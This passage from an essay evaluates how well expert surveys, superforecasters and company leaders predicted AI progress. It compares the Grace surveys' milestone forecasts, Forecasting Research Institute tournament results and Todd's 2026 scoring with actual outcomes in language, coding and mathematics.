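A survey avoids this problem because it records wrong answers as well as right ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied in May and June 2016. About 82% worked in universities and 21% in industry, so most were outside the big labs, though some may have worked in them. Each respondent estimated when AI would reach milestones such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, drawn at random from a list of 32.

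Some of the researchers surveyed gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others gave its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but they didn't, so Grace and colleagues averaged them. Wording had a much larger effect on the most ambitious question. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only within 122 years, so many of them evidently had no settled view.

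The table compares the survey's median dates for language and coding milestones with the years AI reached them. Those years come from Alexander's magazine article about the survey, *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2023 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | 2022 |
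| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 |

All five came one to four years earlier than forecast, which is quite accurate for predictions made before the transformer existed. The researchers did much worse on mathematics. They expected AI to take about 43 years to prove publishable theorems routinely and without help. Ten years later, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The milestone also required AI to choose the theorems, so it arguably hasn't quite been met, but 2059 now looks decades too late.

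Across all the milestones, Alexander found no bias either way, with six early and six late. AI still couldn't fold laundry as well as a shop assistant or beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, though the researchers had expected both by about 2022. Alexander's median dates differ somewhat from the paper's, probably because the answers were combined differently. His median was 2023 for the school essay, which was exactly right, and 2026 for the Python code, which was five years late. Claims that the experts got a milestone right to the year therefore deserve some caution.

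Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which Levermore called fairly good, though it is only a little better than always saying 50%. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Their overall sense of the pace was about right, even though they were poor at telling which milestones would come first.

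### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with about 740 respondents, and the forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the experts expected and none came on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the range in which the experts had been 90% confident. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027.

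Part of the explanation may be that people predict the same number of years away whenever they are asked, as Hsu and Coulom did with Go. The median milestone's predicted date moved three years between the surveys, which were six years apart. It would have moved six years if researchers had repeated the same number of years, and would not have moved if they had accounted for the time that had passed and learned nothing new.

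About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-4 by August 2022, so they could have known that it met some of the milestones in the survey. This private information would have made their forecasts years more accurate. But it can't explain the whole difference, because the experts also gave wrong dates for results that were already public.

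The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament at about the same time. From June to October 2022, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made forecasts with incentives to be accurate. Some were experts in AI or other subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events of many kinds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI:

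| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, the superforecasters more so. Measured in bits, as Amodei's forecast about code was, the experts' advantages on the four rows add up to about six bits. That would be a large lead if the outcomes were independent, but all four probably had the same cause: language models improved faster than expected. If so, the lead is closer to that on a single row, between one and two bits. Forecasts in an earlier contest on the MATH test, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, were also much too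 low. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because experts tend to be optimistic about their own field. The tournament's questions on green technology support the second explanation, since experts on that subject were too optimistic and did worse than superforecasters. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts for the price of green hydrogen were also less accurate.

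Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group typically beat a formula that assumed current trends would continue, or one that assumed nothing would change. The no-change formula did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but it would have done very badly on the AI tests. OpenAI also predicted GPT-3's loss by extending the trend, which anyone could have done once Kaplan and colleagues had published their formula.

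### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In the most recent comparison, which includes company leaders, Todd looked back in October 2026 over 18 months of predictions (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thought that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate predictions.

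Many of the outside forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

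Almost everyone missed the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were more optimistic, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

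Not every outside forecast was too low. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most members of Todd's panel expected a lower score than that a year later. But the median in the survey Epoch AI covered was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

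The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors wrote it outside the labs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. By Todd's figures, it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

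### Different questions, different forecasts

Todd's ranking is good evidence that outsiders were too cautious, but weaker evidence that company leaders knew more. Panel members answered set questions with numbers and deadlines. Company leaders' best-known predictions come from interviews, where they could choose the subject and leave out probabilities, so anyone scoring them has to decide which remarks to count. The leaders also had a reason to sound optimistic, and the most optimistic group was likely to score well over 18 months of unusually fast progress. The same optimism led Geoffrey Hinton to make a wrong prediction about radiologists in 2016.

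Most of these questions were also about how far a known method would go, which is a different problem from predicting a new method but can be harder than it looks. Around the end of 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, then 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. If the score went from 2% to 40% in a year, the odds of solving a problem rose about 33-fold. Nine more months at that rate would give 90%, close to the actual 94%. Starting from 24% instead would give only 54%. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster recent trend would last.

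A new method has no past results to extrapolate from, so nobody in the 2016 survey could have said when the transformer, which didn't exist yet, would reach a given score. Grace and colleagues developed their questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, so the milestones were abilities that people in the field could already imagine. The list has separate entries for writing an essay, coding a simple algorithm and answering several kinds of question, but none for a single program that could do all of these for anyone who typed in a request. The survey therefore can't show whether the respondents would have seen ChatGPT coming.
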